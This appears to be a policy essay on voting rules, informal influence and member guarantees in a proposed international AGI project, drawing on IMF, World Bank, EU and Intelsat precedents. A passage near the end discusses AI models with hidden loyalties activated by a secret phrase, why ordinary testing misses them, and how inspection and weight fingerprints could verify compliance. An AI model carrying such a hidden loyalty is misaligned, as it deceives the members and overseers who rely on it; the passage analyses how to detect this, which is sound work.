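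The two indices make different assumptions about how the other members vote. The Banzhaf index treats every combination of yes and no votes as equally likely, as if each member tossed its own coin, so five or more of the eight founders vote yes 36% of the time. The Shapley–Shubik index treats every number of yes votes from zero to eight as equally likely, so five or more vote yes 44% of the time. The second assumption is probably closer to how allies behave, because they read similar intelligence reports and often change their minds together.

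The 24.9% figure also understates US power. The sociologist James Coleman suggested measuring the power to prevent action separately from the power to start it. A member's power to prevent action is the share of winning groups that would lose if the member left. It is 100% for the US, which has a veto, and 35 out of 93, or 38%, for each other founder. A member's power to start action is the share of losing groups that would win if the member joined. It is 22% for the US and 8% for each other founder. A government that mainly wants to delay dangerous launches should care more about the power to prevent action, if nothing launches when a vote fails.

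MacAskill could also have copied Intelsat's threshold more closely. Intelsat required a margin above the largest member's own votes, so the US could never pass an important decision alone, however large its share became. Suppose the AGI project required support from other members worth 12.5% of the total vote. With 67 votes in total, the US would need 8.4 votes from the others, or five of the eight if their shares were equal. This rule would protect the founders about as much as the founder condition does, at least until large new investors joined.

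### How other organisations limit large members

Around 45% of the international organisations founded after the Second World War use majority voting with one vote per member, according to Forethought. About 35% require unanimity and 20% use weighted votes. Weighted voting is most common in development banks and commodity organisations, while security organisations tend to require unanimity. An AGI project with weighted votes would be unusual because it would be as much a security organisation as a commercial one.

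Forethought's overview is a rough note that draws heavily on conversations with language models, so it isn't a substitute for the charters. It does show how differently existing organisations treat their largest members:

| Body | How it distributes votes | What an important decision needs | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF | Mostly by financial quota | 85% of votes for quota changes | The US alone |
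| ITER | By contribution: about 45% for the EU, 9% for each other member | Unanimity on the budget, new members and many other matters | Any member |
| CERN | One each | Usually a simple majority | Half the members |
| Council of the EU | One each, with a second count by population | Usually 55% of members with 65% of the population | At least four members |
| International Seabed Authority Council | One each, in four chambers | Two thirds overall, with no chamber opposed | More than a third of members, or a majority of one chamber |

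CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has the most equal voting of these bodies. Its members pay in proportion to their national income but have one vote each. Forethought notes that outside observers pushed for weighted voting at the time. CERN's example probably doesn't transfer well to an AGI project, because no country depends on a particle collider for its defence and a member loses little when it is outvoted.

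Vote weights make no difference at ITER on questions that need unanimity. Each of its seven members has 14.3% of the voting power on either index, even though the EU has about five times as many votes as any other member. If ITER instead decided a question by simple majority of the weighted votes, the EU would need only one partner to win, and its Banzhaf index would be 84%. That figure is only an illustration, because Forethought couldn't find the rules of procedure that determine how ITER takes its other decisions.

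The IMF's 85% supermajority rule mainly protects one member, the US. The US has 16.49% of the votes, according to Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota*, so the other 190 members together have 83.51% and can't reach the threshold without it. By comparison, a group of 17 African countries that includes Ethiopia has 1.40% of the votes. The US share of the votes is slightly lower than its 17.42% share of the quotas, the members' financial shares, mostly because the IMF divides about 5% of the votes equally among all members.

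In December 2023, IMF governors with nearly 93% of the votes approved a 50% increase in quotas, as Shalal reported for Reuters. The US must have voted in favour, since the other members don't hold 93% of the votes. But the increase takes effect only when members with 85% of the quotas have consented in writing, according to IMF (2025), and many governments need their legislature's approval first. *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*, by IANS, reported that the US Treasury Secretary was still working to get Congress's approval in October 2026. A president's vote for an AI agreement could likewise have little effect until Congress acted, and a safety measure that took three years would probably arrive too late.

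A rule like the IMF's also makes the original weights hard to change. If the American share of the world economy shrinks, other members can't reduce its votes without its consent. The same would be true of MacAskill's 52%, because changing the treaty takes two thirds of the votes. If China or a group of middle powers caught up with the US in computing power, the US would keep the votes it had negotiated when it was far ahead.

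#### Double majorities

Under a double majority, a proposal must pass two counts. The EU counts both governments and people, which prevents a few large countries from outvoting the rest or many small ones from outvoting most of the population. A normal proposal from the Commission needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 members. If it lacks the necessary share of the population, it can still pass unless at least four members oppose it, so the three largest can't block it alone.

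An amendment to the IMF's founding agreement needs the support of three fifths of the members, who must together hold 85% of the votes, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement*. The three-fifths requirement stops a few large economies from changing the agreement over the objections of most members, without weakening the American veto. MacAskill's founder condition likewise gives the smaller founders some power to block the US but none to overrule it.

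#### Chambers

The International Seabed Authority goes further by giving groups with different interests their own chambers in its Council. The largest consumers of the minerals, the largest investors in seabed mining and the main exporters each have a chamber of four seats, and developing countries form the fourth chamber. A decision on an important matter needs two thirds of the whole Council, and it fails if a majority of any chamber opposes it. Three of the four investors can therefore stop a decision that the Council's other 33 members support.

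In an AI body, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could have their own chamber as suppliers to the chip industry. Under a rule like the Seabed Authority's, any three of them could block a launch. This would turn their bargaining power over chipmaking equipment into a formal right, so they wouldn't have to threaten an embargo that would hurt their own firms.

But a chamber protects a member only if that member's interests match those of the others in it. South Korea might want quick access to new models while Germany wanted more testing. Countries left out of every small chamber would also have good reason to complain. Chambers might not secure American participation either. A 1994 agreement introduced them at the Seabed Authority, but they didn't persuade the US to join.

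#### Vote caps

A cap reduces the largest member's votes without changing how much it invests. Suppose only the nine founders of MacAskill's project vote, and Intelsat's 40% cap applies to the US. The other eight would divide the remaining 60% almost equally. The following table compares this with the other rules for major decisions:

| Rule for major decisions | Partners the US needs | US veto? | US: Banzhaf, Shapley–Shubik | Each other founder: Banzhaf, Shapley–Shubik |
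|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of votes, no cap | None | Yes | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| Two thirds of votes, 40% cap | Four | Yes | 36.8%, 55.6% | 7.9%, 5.6% |
| Two thirds of votes and of founders, no cap | Five | Yes | 24.9%, 44.4% | 9.4%, 6.9% |
| 40% cap, and either two thirds of votes or all but three founders | Four | No | 22.0%, 22.2% | 9.8%, 9.7% |

The cap leaves the US with more power than the founder condition does, even though the cap takes away nearly half of the American votes and the founder condition takes none. A US negotiator might therefore prefer to accept the cap, which looks like the greater concession, and the other founders should be wary of giving up the founder condition to get it.

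Only the last rule lets the others overrule the US. The US accepted a similar rule for satellites in the 1970s, after it had used its early majority to influence the type of satellite system. It seems unlikely to accept the same rule for AGI before anyone has built it. The founder condition requires the US to concede much less and still gives the others real power, so of these four rules, it is probably the best one with a reasonable chance of US agreement.

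### The objection that indices ignore preferences

Both indices are calculated from the voting rule alone and leave out what the members want. For this reason, in the 1990s, the political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis criticised the use of such indices to study the EU. Governments that want similar things vote together much more often than governments that don't, and some combinations of governments that are counted in the indices will almost never occur.

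In the earlier example about the pace of launches, the indices give B and C the same power under a two-thirds rule, which is a fifth each on the Banzhaf index. But if launches stop when the members reach no decision and A makes the proposals, A can get B to agree to a much faster pace than C would accept. A then has no reason to ask for C's vote, so C has no influence on the pace.

In MacAskill's project, four of the eight smaller founders (the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the US. If these four always voted with the US, it would need only one more founder to meet the founder condition. If each of the other four independently had an even chance of supporting an American proposal, the proposal would fail only when all four opposed it. It would therefore pass 94% of the time, compared with 36% if all eight voted independently with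 even odds. The choice of founders can thus weaken a double majority as much as a change to the threshold can.

Defenders of the indices reply that a charter has to last for decades, and nobody knows which countries will agree about technology that doesn't exist yet. A government that designs a rule around today's alliances may be badly protected when they change. The indices leave out current preferences so that they measure what the rule itself gives each member. For example, the other four Five Eyes countries might usually support the US but oppose it over a model they thought could escape control. The founder condition would protect them in that vote even if they had never used it before.

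This reply works well for comparing charters but less well for predicting decisions. A veto is informative whatever the members want, and so is an index of zero, which means that a member's vote can never change the result. The difference between 7% and 9% is much less informative, because a small change in who agrees with whom could easily outweigh it. A prospective member should first check whether a rule leaves it with no power at all, as MacAskill's draft treaty might. It can then test the rule on a few disputes it considers likely, such as a launch that the US wants and most of its allies don't.

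## Influence outside the vote in existing organisations

Voting rules matter less in a body that rarely votes. The boards of the IMF and the World Bank seldom take formal votes, according to Forethought, and the IMF's directors try to reach consensus instead. The US has about a sixth of the IMF's votes, enough to block a few kinds of decision but far too few to pass one alone. If the US usually gets its way there, the reason must be something other than its votes.

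Since no joint body has yet built or limited frontier AI, the evidence comes from international lenders, the UN and the EU.

### How a member gets its way without a vote

At the IMF, the staff negotiate a loan with the borrowing country. The Executive Board can't amend the proposal, so the managing director can make the board a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Stone (2008), in *The Scope of IMF Conditionality*, argues that the US can informally take over this power because its officials influence the proposal while it is still a draft. Most other members don't try to influence the draft, because they expect to agree with the US in most cases and are content to leave the work to it.

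Stone calls the arrangement between the US and the IMF informal governance. In ordinary times, the IMF follows its formal procedures and the staff design each programme themselves. When a case matters greatly to the US, the US takes temporary control.

Secrecy makes this easier. The IMF's directors don't see the briefs that set the limits of a negotiation or the reports that staff write when they return. IMF officials told Stone that this was necessary because a director might reveal the staff's bottom line to the borrower. The rule formally restricts every director equally, but the American director routinely interviewed the heads of missions to Latin America before and after their trips, and senior US Treasury officials were closely involved in the negotiations with Mexico, Russia, Indonesia and South Korea. The IMF's headquarters are in Washington, which makes such contact easier.

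Members with few officials have the opposite problem. Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank shareholding review must deliver a better deal for African governments* (2025) describes the African directors at the World Bank as chronically short of time and voice. The organisation campaigns for reform, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but the complaint is plausible because small members share a director, who has to cast all their votes the same way even if they disagree.

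Staffing can give a member influence without anyone issuing an instruction. By custom, an American heads the World Bank and a European heads the IMF. An online summary of Clark and Dolan's *Pleasing the Principal* (2020) puts US citizens at about 25% of World Bank staff between 2006 and 2015, compared with about 6% for the next largest nationality. Countries aligned with the US got softer loan conditions, which dealt more with planning and reporting than with laws and budgets. But the summary reports no evidence that these countries traded favours with the US for them. The staff may have shared American views about good policy, or guessed what Washington would accept. Either would be hard to detect, because Washington would not have had to contact the staff.

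Funding an organisation lets a member act partly with other members' money. If a member supplies 17% of a lender's resources and steers a $100 million loan to an ally, the other members supply $83 million of it. The IMF can also lend without the approval of the US Congress, which makes it convenient for a president who wants to help a friendly government quickly.

Firms can also use their home governments' influence. Malik and Stone found that well-connected multinational firms lobby the World Bank to release money it has withheld from underperforming projects. They argue that the lobbying works partly because the US and Japan have informal influence at the bank and respond to their companies' interests.

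Finally, a strong member benefits from being able to leave. Stone argues that the other leading states tolerate American interventions in the IMF because they make it more valuable to the US, which might otherwise act outside it. The US doesn't have to threaten anything for this to work. But it can't intervene too often, because weaker states would then have less reason to take part.

### Evidence that the strongest member gets its way

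Stone tested his account with the IMF's records on 96 countries that had programmes between 1992 and 2002. He sorted loan conditions into 19 categories, such as privatisation and limits on the budget deficit, and counted how many categories applied at each of 2,794 points across these programmes. On average, about six applied. He measured a country's importance to the US by how much American aid it received.

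Among financially vulnerable countries with capable governments, one standard deviation more American aid was associated with a third fewer categories of conditions, or four instead of six. The vulnerable countries depended heavily on trade, spent a lot of their export income on debt payments and had a lot of debt due within a year. For countries that were less vulnerable than average on all three measures, more aid was not associated with fewer categories. If their governments also had little capacity, more aid was associated with conditions about 20% broader, though few programmes fell into this group.

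This pattern is what one would expect if allies asked Washington for help only in an emergency. It is also hard to explain otherwise. Even if richer or better-run countries got both more aid and easier terms, that wouldn't explain why aid helped only the vulnerable ones. Still, Stone measured aid and conditions, not the interventions themselves. How often a country voted with the US at the UN, another measure of closeness, had no detectable effect on the conditions.

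Stone (2004) gives a more direct example. Pakistan lost access to IMF money after it tested a nuclear weapon and got it back when it agreed to cooperate with a US-led operation. American influence can also make the terms stricter, as in Indonesia, where the US insisted on intrusive conditions for the financial sector over the objections of other board members.

The UN Security Council allows a cleaner comparison because ten of its 15 members serve two-year terms and can't be re-elected immediately, so researchers can compare the same country before, during and after its term. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) studies foreign aid this way. *Global Horse Trading* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2008) examines whether members were more likely to have an IMF programme, and *Development aid and international politics* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2009)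 does the same for World Bank projects.

| Study | Sample | What changed with a council seat |
|---|---|---|
| Kuziemko and Werker | Developing countries, with US aid data for 1946–2001 | US aid rose by 59% and UN aid by 8% |
| Dreher and colleagues on the IMF | 197 countries, 1951–2004 | 34% had an IMF programme, compared with 28% of other countries; loans were no larger |
| Dreher and colleagues on the World Bank | 157 countries, 1970–2004 | More World Bank projects; loans were no larger |

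Kuziemko and Werker considered three explanations for the extra aid. The US might be buying votes, a seat might draw attention to a poor country's needs, or a country's growing international standing might bring it both a seat and more aid. The timing favours vote buying. Aid rose sharply in the year of a country's election and returned to its old level almost as soon as the term ended, whereas attention or standing would probably have faded more slowly. The increase was also larger in years with a major diplomatic event. A press report archived by Global Policy Forum puts the extra American aid at $16 million in an average year and $45 million in an important one.

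The rise in UN aid came mostly from the children's agency UNICEF, which Kuziemko and Werker say the US has long controlled. A UNICEF spokesman challenged the study, and Kuziemko said it had found no "smoking gun".

The IMF result is real but modest. The gap of six percentage points falls to 4.2 when Dreher and colleagues allow for lasting differences between countries. Even using the larger figure, about 28 of every 34 council members with a programme would have had one anyway. The effect appeared only among low and middle income countries, the ones that might trade a vote for a loan. Loan size did not change, which Dreher and colleagues suggest may reflect a limit on how far the large shareholders can influence the IMF. They also attribute the influence to the major shareholders as a group, who can all agree that it is useful for a council member to owe them a favour. The result is therefore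 weaker evidence about what the US could do if Japan and the Europeans objected.

These payments are surprising if one looks only at voting power. On the Shapley–Shubik index, each of the five permanent members has 19.6% of the power in the Security Council, and each rotating member has less than 0.2%. Dreher and colleagues suggest that the US pays for spare votes in case some supporters change their minds, and because a nearly unanimous vote makes a military campaign look more legitimate at home. This is a form of dominance, but a rather expensive one, since the strong member has to give the weak one something even though the weak one's vote almost never changes the result.

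None of the three studies shows that the money changed a vote. Later research on recorded votes from 1946 to 2015 comes closer to showing this. Countries allied with the US received more American aid when they voted with it, while less friendly countries that voted with it received IMF and World Bank loans. Members that voted against it received neither. But the US may have been rewarding some countries for votes they would have cast anyway.

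Money also affects who gets a seat. *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) found that states giving more aid are more likely to be elected. This probably doesn't undermine the earlier results much, because Kuziemko and Werker studied developing countries, most of which receive aid rather than give it.

Japan's influence at the Asian Development Bank suggests that the pattern isn't peculiar to the US. Stone reports that the US firmly stopped Japan from interfering in the IMF's programmes in Indonesia and South Korea. Japan is in a stronger position at the Asian Development Bank, where it and the US are the two largest shareholders and every president has been Japanese. In 2006, the economist Christopher Kilby found signs that Japanese and American interests influenced which countries the bank lent to. Daniel Lim and James Vreeland reported in 2013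 that Asian countries also received more loans from the bank while they sat on the Security Council, especially after 1985, when Japan began to seek a larger international role. These studies have the same weakness as the others, because they link lending to what Japan probably wanted without any record of Japan asking for it.

### Evidence that weaker members often do well

Researchers have found much less dominance in the EU. The political scientist Robert Thomson and his colleagues interviewed people closely involved in negotiations over controversial EU laws. For each disputed question, they placed every government's preferred outcome and the final decision on a scale from 0 to 100, then measured the distance between them. Large states did not clearly get closer to their preferred outcomes than small ones, although they had more votes.

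This is good evidence that large states don't simply dictate EU law, but weaker evidence that they have no more influence than small ones, because a government can be close to the outcome by luck. Suppose a small state wants 40 and a large one wants 90. Without the large state, the decision would have been 40, but the large state moves it to 60. That is 20 points from the small state's ideal and 30 from the large state's, so the large state looks less successful even though it changed the decision in its favour.

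Weak members may also avoid asking for things they don't expect to get. If a small state wants 10 but asks for 50 because it knows 10 has no chance, a decision of 60 appears to leave it only 10 points from what it wanted, when the real distance is 50. Careful interviews can uncover some of this, since an official may admit what a government really wanted, but they can't easily uncover proposals that nobody made.

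The same problem affects the research on lending, because a country that expects a refusal may never apply for a loan. Stone tried to correct for this by estimating separately how likely a country was to want a programme and how likely the IMF was to grant one. But the records show only which countries had programmes, so his estimates depend on the model correctly inferring whether the other countries didn't want one or couldn't get one. A strong member's record can also overstate its power. If the US avoids disputes it expects to lose, it will win most of those it enters.

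Developing countries can also gain informal influence. Kaja and Werker (2010), in *Corporate Governance at the World Bank and the Dilemma of Global Governance*, found that developing countries on the World Bank's board could expect more than twice as much lending as others from the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development, the arm that lends mostly to middle-income countries. The extra lending averaged $60 million. Kaja and Werker think informal rules and norms in the boardroom explain this better than voting power does.

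So the US is not the only member that benefits from access. But the finding covers developing countries in general and doesn't show that the smallest borrowers do well. The bonus was larger when many countries wanted loans, particularly for those in the most influential seats. Kaja and Werker found no significant effect at the International Development Association, which lends to the poorest countries. Since most countries rarely or never sit on the board, part of the bonus may come at the expense of developing countries without a seat. The US may also have had no objection to these loans, in which case they don't show that a borrower can get a loan the US opposes.

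An organisation's staff can have considerable independence, which is another reason to doubt that the strongest member always wins. The political scientist Ranjit Lall argued in 2017 that international organisations perform badly mainly when states use them for narrow national interests. He compared organisations using governments' official evaluations and found that those with more independence in practice performed better. In his account, a charter can't guarantee this independence, and staff get it from alliances with outside partners, such as charities and other organisations, and from doing work too technical for governments to control closely. It is hard to be sure that independence causes better performance, because governments may also leave an organisation alone when it is doing well.

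Stone's results also support the view that the IMF's staff have real independence. In countries that received no American aid, financial vulnerability had no effect on the number of conditions, so the staff didn't take advantage of desperate borrowers to impose as many conditions as possible. He thinks states gave the IMF this much freedom because its major members agree on most of its long-term aims and conflict mostly over when to make exceptions. He argues that the World Trade Organization has less freedom because its members have lasting conflicts over trade and the weaker ones feared that stronger rivals would capture it.

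Differences between the EU and the IMF help reconcile the findings about them. No EU government has as large an advantage over the others as the US has at the IMF, and EU governments negotiate hundreds of laws with one another, so a government that gives way today can expect something in return later. At the IMF, the US has far more officials, money and alternatives than any other member, but it intervenes only in some cases. A project in which one country had most of the computing power would be at least as unequal as the IMF, and probably more so.

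### COMSAT and the management of Intelsat

The closest precedent for a company running an AI project on behalf of several governments is COMSAT, the American company that managed Intelsat's satellite system for its first 15 years. Congress created COMSAT in 1962. Forethought reports that half of its shares went to telecommunications companies and half to the general public. Each group had six directors, and the US president appointed three more.

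COMSAT both ran the Intelsat system and, as the American representative on its governing committee, cast the largest block of votes on how to run it. This would be an obvious conflict of interest in most organisations, but the other members had little choice but to accept it because they had no rival system.

COMSAT had ordered the first satellite before the founding agreement existed, so it had already made the first technical decision when the partners joined. It then hired other companies through competitive tenders. The committee had to approve important contracts under the special majority, but a manager that writes the specifications and compares the bids can rule out many options before any member sees them. Members' companies were supposed to receive contracts in proportion to their country's investment, but only if their price and quality were competitive. With the US so far ahead,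 this condition must have favoured American firms.

Intelsat's choice of satellite shows how much an early technical decision can matter. AT&T had been developing a medium-altitude system, which was closer to being ready but needed more satellites and much more expensive ground stations. The US government wanted geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on the Earth. They suited its plan to reach developing countries, and the Defense Department liked them because the ground stations could be simple and perhaps portable. Intelsat adopted the geostationary system.

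The American preference also benefited many weaker members, since poor countries could afford the ground stations more easily. It is hard to know how much COMSAT's position as manager contributed, because the US also had most of the votes and a large technical lead, and all three advantages favoured the same outcome.

The partners had some protection against having information withheld from them. They had free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data, and they could own and operate their own ground stations. But American export rules limited what Intelsat could learn from military satellite programmes, and the US controlled the rockets that launched the satellites. The partners' right to see the manager's files was therefore of little help when the information or equipment belonged to the US government.

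The permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 required COMSAT to hand over management to Intelsat's own staff, but the transition lasted until 1979. The US had tried to prolong the temporary arrangements to exploit its technical monopoly. Intelsat could tolerate such delay because it could correct an early mistake with its next generation of equipment. Delay would be far more harmful in an AGI project if the partners won control of the management only after the first AGI had been trained and deployed.

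### The same channels in a body for frontier AI

These lessons come from satellites, lending and EU law. Applying them to frontier AI is an inference that nobody has tested in a joint AI project. It is worth taking seriously because such a project would combine several channels of influence that are separate elsewhere. The same country could host the project, supply the contractor and control access to the most sensitive information.

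#### The contracted laboratory

If the members of MacAskill's project hire an American laboratory, its staff will know much more about the model than the board and will prepare most of the board's options. Suppose the members want six more months of testing, and the laboratory replies that this would leave the computing cluster idle and cost $5 billion. A board without its own engineers can't tell whether the laboratory is giving an honest figure, or whether it could use the cluster for something else.

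A laboratory's interests can also differ from those of the US government. The government might want to hold back a model that helps people find weaknesses in military networks, while the laboratory wants to sell it. Such disagreements could help weaker members, who might find an ally in either. But if the board withholds a payment because the laboratory has failed a safety requirement, the laboratory will probably complain to the government, much as the firms in Malik and Stone's research used their governments' influence at the World Bank.

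Replacing the contractor would be difficult because, even if the members owned the model, the people who know how to train and fix it would still work for the company. Using two laboratories would give the members someone else to ask, but it would also give more people access to the secrets. If both laboratories were American, this arrangement would do little to reduce US influence.

#### Data centres in one country

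The IMF's location gives American officials easier access to its staff. A country that hosts a data centre has much more direct power, because it controls the electricity supply, export licences and foreign engineers' visas, and its courts can order the company to hand over records. None of this requires a vote, and much of it would be legal under the host's ordinary laws.

The host might not have to use this power. If the project's managers know that a certain kind of research would upset officials in Washington, they may not propose it, and the other members will never learn that it was an option. Influence over the World Bank's staff may work in the same way, through what people expect rather than what anyone tells them. Spreading the data centres across several countries would weaken the effect, but only if each site could do useful work without the others. A small site in Canada that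 depended on software updates from California would give Canada little independence.

#### Security clearances

An AI project would have better reasons for secrecy than the IMF does, because a leaked report on a model's dangerous abilities could help someone exploit them. But members whose officials lacked security clearances would not fully understand what they were voting on. If the US issued the clearances, it could choose which foreign officials saw the full test results.

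The smaller founders might not be affected equally. Forethought points out that sharing information would be easier if membership were limited to the Five Eyes countries. In MacAskill's larger group of nine, the British and Australian representatives might therefore see full test results while the Japanese and German ones received only a summary. All would have the same right to vote, but a government that has read only a summary will find it hard to object to a launch. If it asks for a delay until it knows more, the others can accuse it of holding up the project without a reason.

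#### Technical knowledge

Even with full access, a member needs people who can understand what they see. A large member could send 50 specialists to follow the project, while a small one might send a diplomat and two engineers who also had to cover every other technology treaty. Small members would probably be even shorter of time than African directors at the World Bank, because frontier AI is a more difficult subject and changes faster.

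Lall's work suggests that this complexity could protect the project's staff from government interference, but it would not necessarily help the weaker members. Influence passes to whoever can follow the technical work, which may be one or two governments or, if no government can, the laboratory's engineers. Small members could pool their experts or use AI systems to analyse the reports, though they would then be relying on a model built by the contractor for unbiased analysis of the contractor's work.

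#### Fewer reasons for restraint

The US has a reason to limit its interference at the IMF, because the organisation handles many cases and would lose its members' trust if the US interfered in all of them. An AGI project might have only a few major decisions, such as which company to hire, which values to train into the model and when to deploy it. The US could intervene in all of these and still leave most of the project's daily work alone.

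The members would also have lasting disagreements about military use and acceptable risk. If Stone is right about why trade negotiators gave the World Trade Organization so little freedom, weaker states should be reluctant to hand such decisions to a project on American soil, though they might do it anyway because their alternatives are poor. A US threat to leave would also be stronger than at the IMF. If the US left the IMF, the other members would still have an organisation that could lend money, but if the US left an AGI project, it might keep the laboratory and half of the computing power.

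## Rights and guarantees for weaker members in the charter

A member that expects to lose most votes can ask for rights that hold however the votes go. The charter might require broad consent for certain decisions, forbid some kinds of AI, or promise every member a share of the profits. These rights are most useful when the weaker member can use them without the stronger one's permission. Many rights in existing proposals are weaker than they look because the strongest member can control the vote on whether anyone has violated them.

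### Reserved matters

A reserved matter is a decision that the charter lists as needing more than the ordinary majority, so weaker members can stop it by withholding their support. MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought has nine of them. It mostly leaves open what happens if a vote fails, but these are the likely results:

| Major decision | Likely result if the vote fails |
|---|---|
| Which laboratory develops AGI | No contract |
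| Constraints on the model spec | No new constraint |
| When to deploy a model | No launch |
| When to release a model's weights | The weights stay closed |
| Whether a private company gets the intellectual property | The project keeps it |
| Whether to exclude a willing applicant | The applicant joins |
| Whether a non-member is in good standing | Unclear |
| Amendments to the treaty | The treaty stays as it is |
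| Enforcement of the agreements | Nobody enforces them |

Blocking power helps a cautious ally with launches and weights, but it works against that ally in two other rows. If the members can't agree on constraints for the model spec, the US could presumably use its ordinary majority to write the spec without those constraints. And if the US breaks the agreement, the others can't enforce it, because that takes two thirds of the votes and they can't reach two thirds without the US. The exclusion rule gives outsiders some protection, because the US couldn't keep out a country that met the conditions unless enough allies agreed.

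MacAskill keeps the list short so that the US can decide everything else quickly, which makes the project more attractive to it, while the allies still get a say on the most important questions. This is a reasonable trade, because every item on the list takes time and gives somebody another chance to hold out for a concession. But it only works if the US can't move important questions off the list, and the draft has no rule for deciding whether a question is major.

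One solution would be to let any four of the nine founders declare a question major. Under the founder condition in MacAskill's summary, four founders can already block a major decision, so this wouldn't create new veto holders. But it would let them block almost anything, so the US would probably refuse. A panel of lawyers with two weeks to decide whether a question falls under one of the nine headings would be slower than an American ruling, but easier for the US to accept than the four-founder rule.

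Even with a fair referee, a series of ordinary decisions can settle a major one. The members might approve a $1 billion contract with a laboratory, and an ordinary majority could then extend it ten times, until replacing the laboratory would set the project back by years. Before a vote on deployment, the same majority could build the data centres to serve the model, sign contracts with customers and announce a date. The allies could still vote against deployment, but that would waste the money already spent.

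The size of training runs isn't on the list either. If each run is three times as large as the last, four ordinary decisions make the runs 81 times as large. The charter could instead require a new vote for any run more than ten times the size of the largest one that members have approved as a major decision. The third increase would then trigger a vote, since it brings the total to 27 times. A developer could still avoid this limit by improving its algorithms instead of using more computing power, so the charter would also need a trigger based on what the models can do.

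### A ban on AI that is loyal to one country

Some protections restrict what the members may build, however they vote. In MacAskill's plan, the most important of these is a ban on AI loyal to a single country or person. It would protect everybody, including people outside the project, from a government that used AGI to make its power permanent. MacAskill thinks the two main benefits of an international project are preventing the leading country from sliding into dictatorship and securing a monopoly on developing AGI.

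In the draft treaty, however, the ban is only an example of a constraint that the members should adopt by a two-thirds vote. If they can't agree on the wording, there is no ban. Writing the ban into the treaty itself would be safer, because the US would then need the allies' votes to remove it.

The members would then have to agree on what loyalty means. A model that obeys American export law will treat a Japanese engineer differently from an American one, which some members would call loyalty and others compliance. A narrower rule is easier to check. For example, it could forbid training the model to hide information from some members' officials, or to follow one government's orders when they conflict with the agreed spec.

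Testing the finished model wouldn't be enough to verify compliance with a rule against hidden loyalties. Suppose a hidden loyalty affects one request in a million. Testers who try 10,000 ordinary requests have about a 1% chance of seeing it, and they would need about 3 million for a 95% chance. If the loyalty appears only after a secret phrase, ordinary testing will almost never reveal it.

Inspectors would therefore need to see how the company made the model, including the training data, the instructions to the people who rated its answers, and a record of every stage of training. They would also need to confirm that the model in use is the one they inspected. They could compute a digital fingerprint of the inspected model's weights, a short code that changes if anybody alters them, and compare it with the fingerprint of the copy running in each data centre. These checks would have to cover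 any military data centres, where a government would be most likely to refuse them and a loyal model would be most dangerous.

All this would show foreign inspectors some of the project's most valuable secrets, and it would take time. A six-week inspection hardly matters to a project a year ahead of its rivals, but it uses up most of a two-month lead.

Even with honest inspection, the ban wouldn't stop a neutral model from serving one country far more than the others if that country has most of the computing power and sole access to the strongest version. The draft treaty also doesn't clearly prevent a member from retraining its copy later. It requires that nobody can realistically turn the models into "unsafe" ones, but its definition of "safe" covers only loss of control and catastrophic misuse by rogue actors, so an AI that obeys only one president could meet it. Changing the definition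 to rule out such loyalty would be an easy improvement.

### Promised benefits

Benefits can protect a country that has no influence over decisions. In MacAskill's plan, members receive profits in proportion to their investment and may buy frontier chips. Non-members in good standing receive a share of the profits, may buy access to some models and may trade in AI products. They also receive commitments that nobody will use AI to violate their sovereignty and that they will get "a fair share of newly-valuable resources". MacAskill considers this fairer and also wants to give these countries a reason not to steal the models or race against the project.

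The most precise of these promises is the 10% equity reserve, split half per country and half by population. The table shows what it could pay, again assuming that 190 countries with 8 billion people qualify, members included. The project's profit for the year is $1 trillion, a figure chosen only to make the shares easy to compare:

| | State of 1 million people | State of 1.4 billion people |
|---|---|---|
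| Share from the equal half | 0.0263% | 0.0263% |
| Share from the population half | 0.0006% | 0.8750% |
| Total share | 0.027% | 0.90% |
| Payment | $269 million | $9.0 billion |
| Payment per person | $269 | $6.44 |

The formula favors small states. If the whole reserve were divided by population, each person's share would be $12.50, and the small state would receive $12.5 million instead of $269 million. If it were divided equally among countries, both states would receive $526 million. Each state gets about half of what it would receive under the formula it would prefer, which makes this a fairly good compromise. Neither state would become rich, and even in a year with $1 trillion in profit, the populous state's payment would be a poor replacement for the wages its citizens might lose to AGI.

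A share of profit is also easy to shrink. Suppose the project licenses its models to an American company so cheaply that the company earns most of the money and the project's own profit is only $50 billion. The small state then gets about $13 million. The draft treats licensing the models as a major decision, but setting the fee might count as an ordinary one. A share of all revenue from the models, including what the licensed companies earn, would be harder to shrink, though investors would like it less.

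The benefits also depend on good standing. The condition about unauthorised training is fairly clear, but a country can also lose its standing through "other aggressive action" against members, which could cover a trade embargo or even a hostile speech. The draft doesn't specify who receives the lost share. If it goes to the members, a finding against the populous state in the table would be worth $9 billion a year to the countries that vote on it. The charter could remove this incentive to rule against a member by requiring the money to be held until the country regained its standing.

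Promises of access have a similar weakness. In his summary, MacAskill offers non-members "cheap" access to models, but the draft treaty only lets them buy access to models that the project chooses to open. A price cap and a rule against charging countries different prices would strengthen the promise.

The sovereignty commitment protects countries against the worst outcome, but it is the hardest promise for them to enforce. If a member uses AI to enter a non-member's military network, the victim may never find out. If it does, it has to ask the project to enforce the commitment, which is a major decision that non-members can't vote on. A small state would be better protected by something it already holds, such as chips on its own soil or its own copy of a model, but the project would be reluctant to hand these out.

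### Expert boards and access to information

A weaker member can't use any of these rights if it doesn't know what the project is doing. The most detailed design for keeping members informed comes from *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), published by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. *Building CERN for AI* proposes a European laboratory for trustworthy general-purpose AI, costing €30–35 billion over its first three years. The laboratory's members would be EU states and other countries in the European Economic Area, plus partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada.

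A board of national politicians would control strategy. Petropoulos and colleagues prefer politicians to scientists because AI is already political, and they think a board that only looks neutral would invite hidden influence. Voting power could depend partly on investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. An executive director would run the laboratory day to day and report to the board every quarter.

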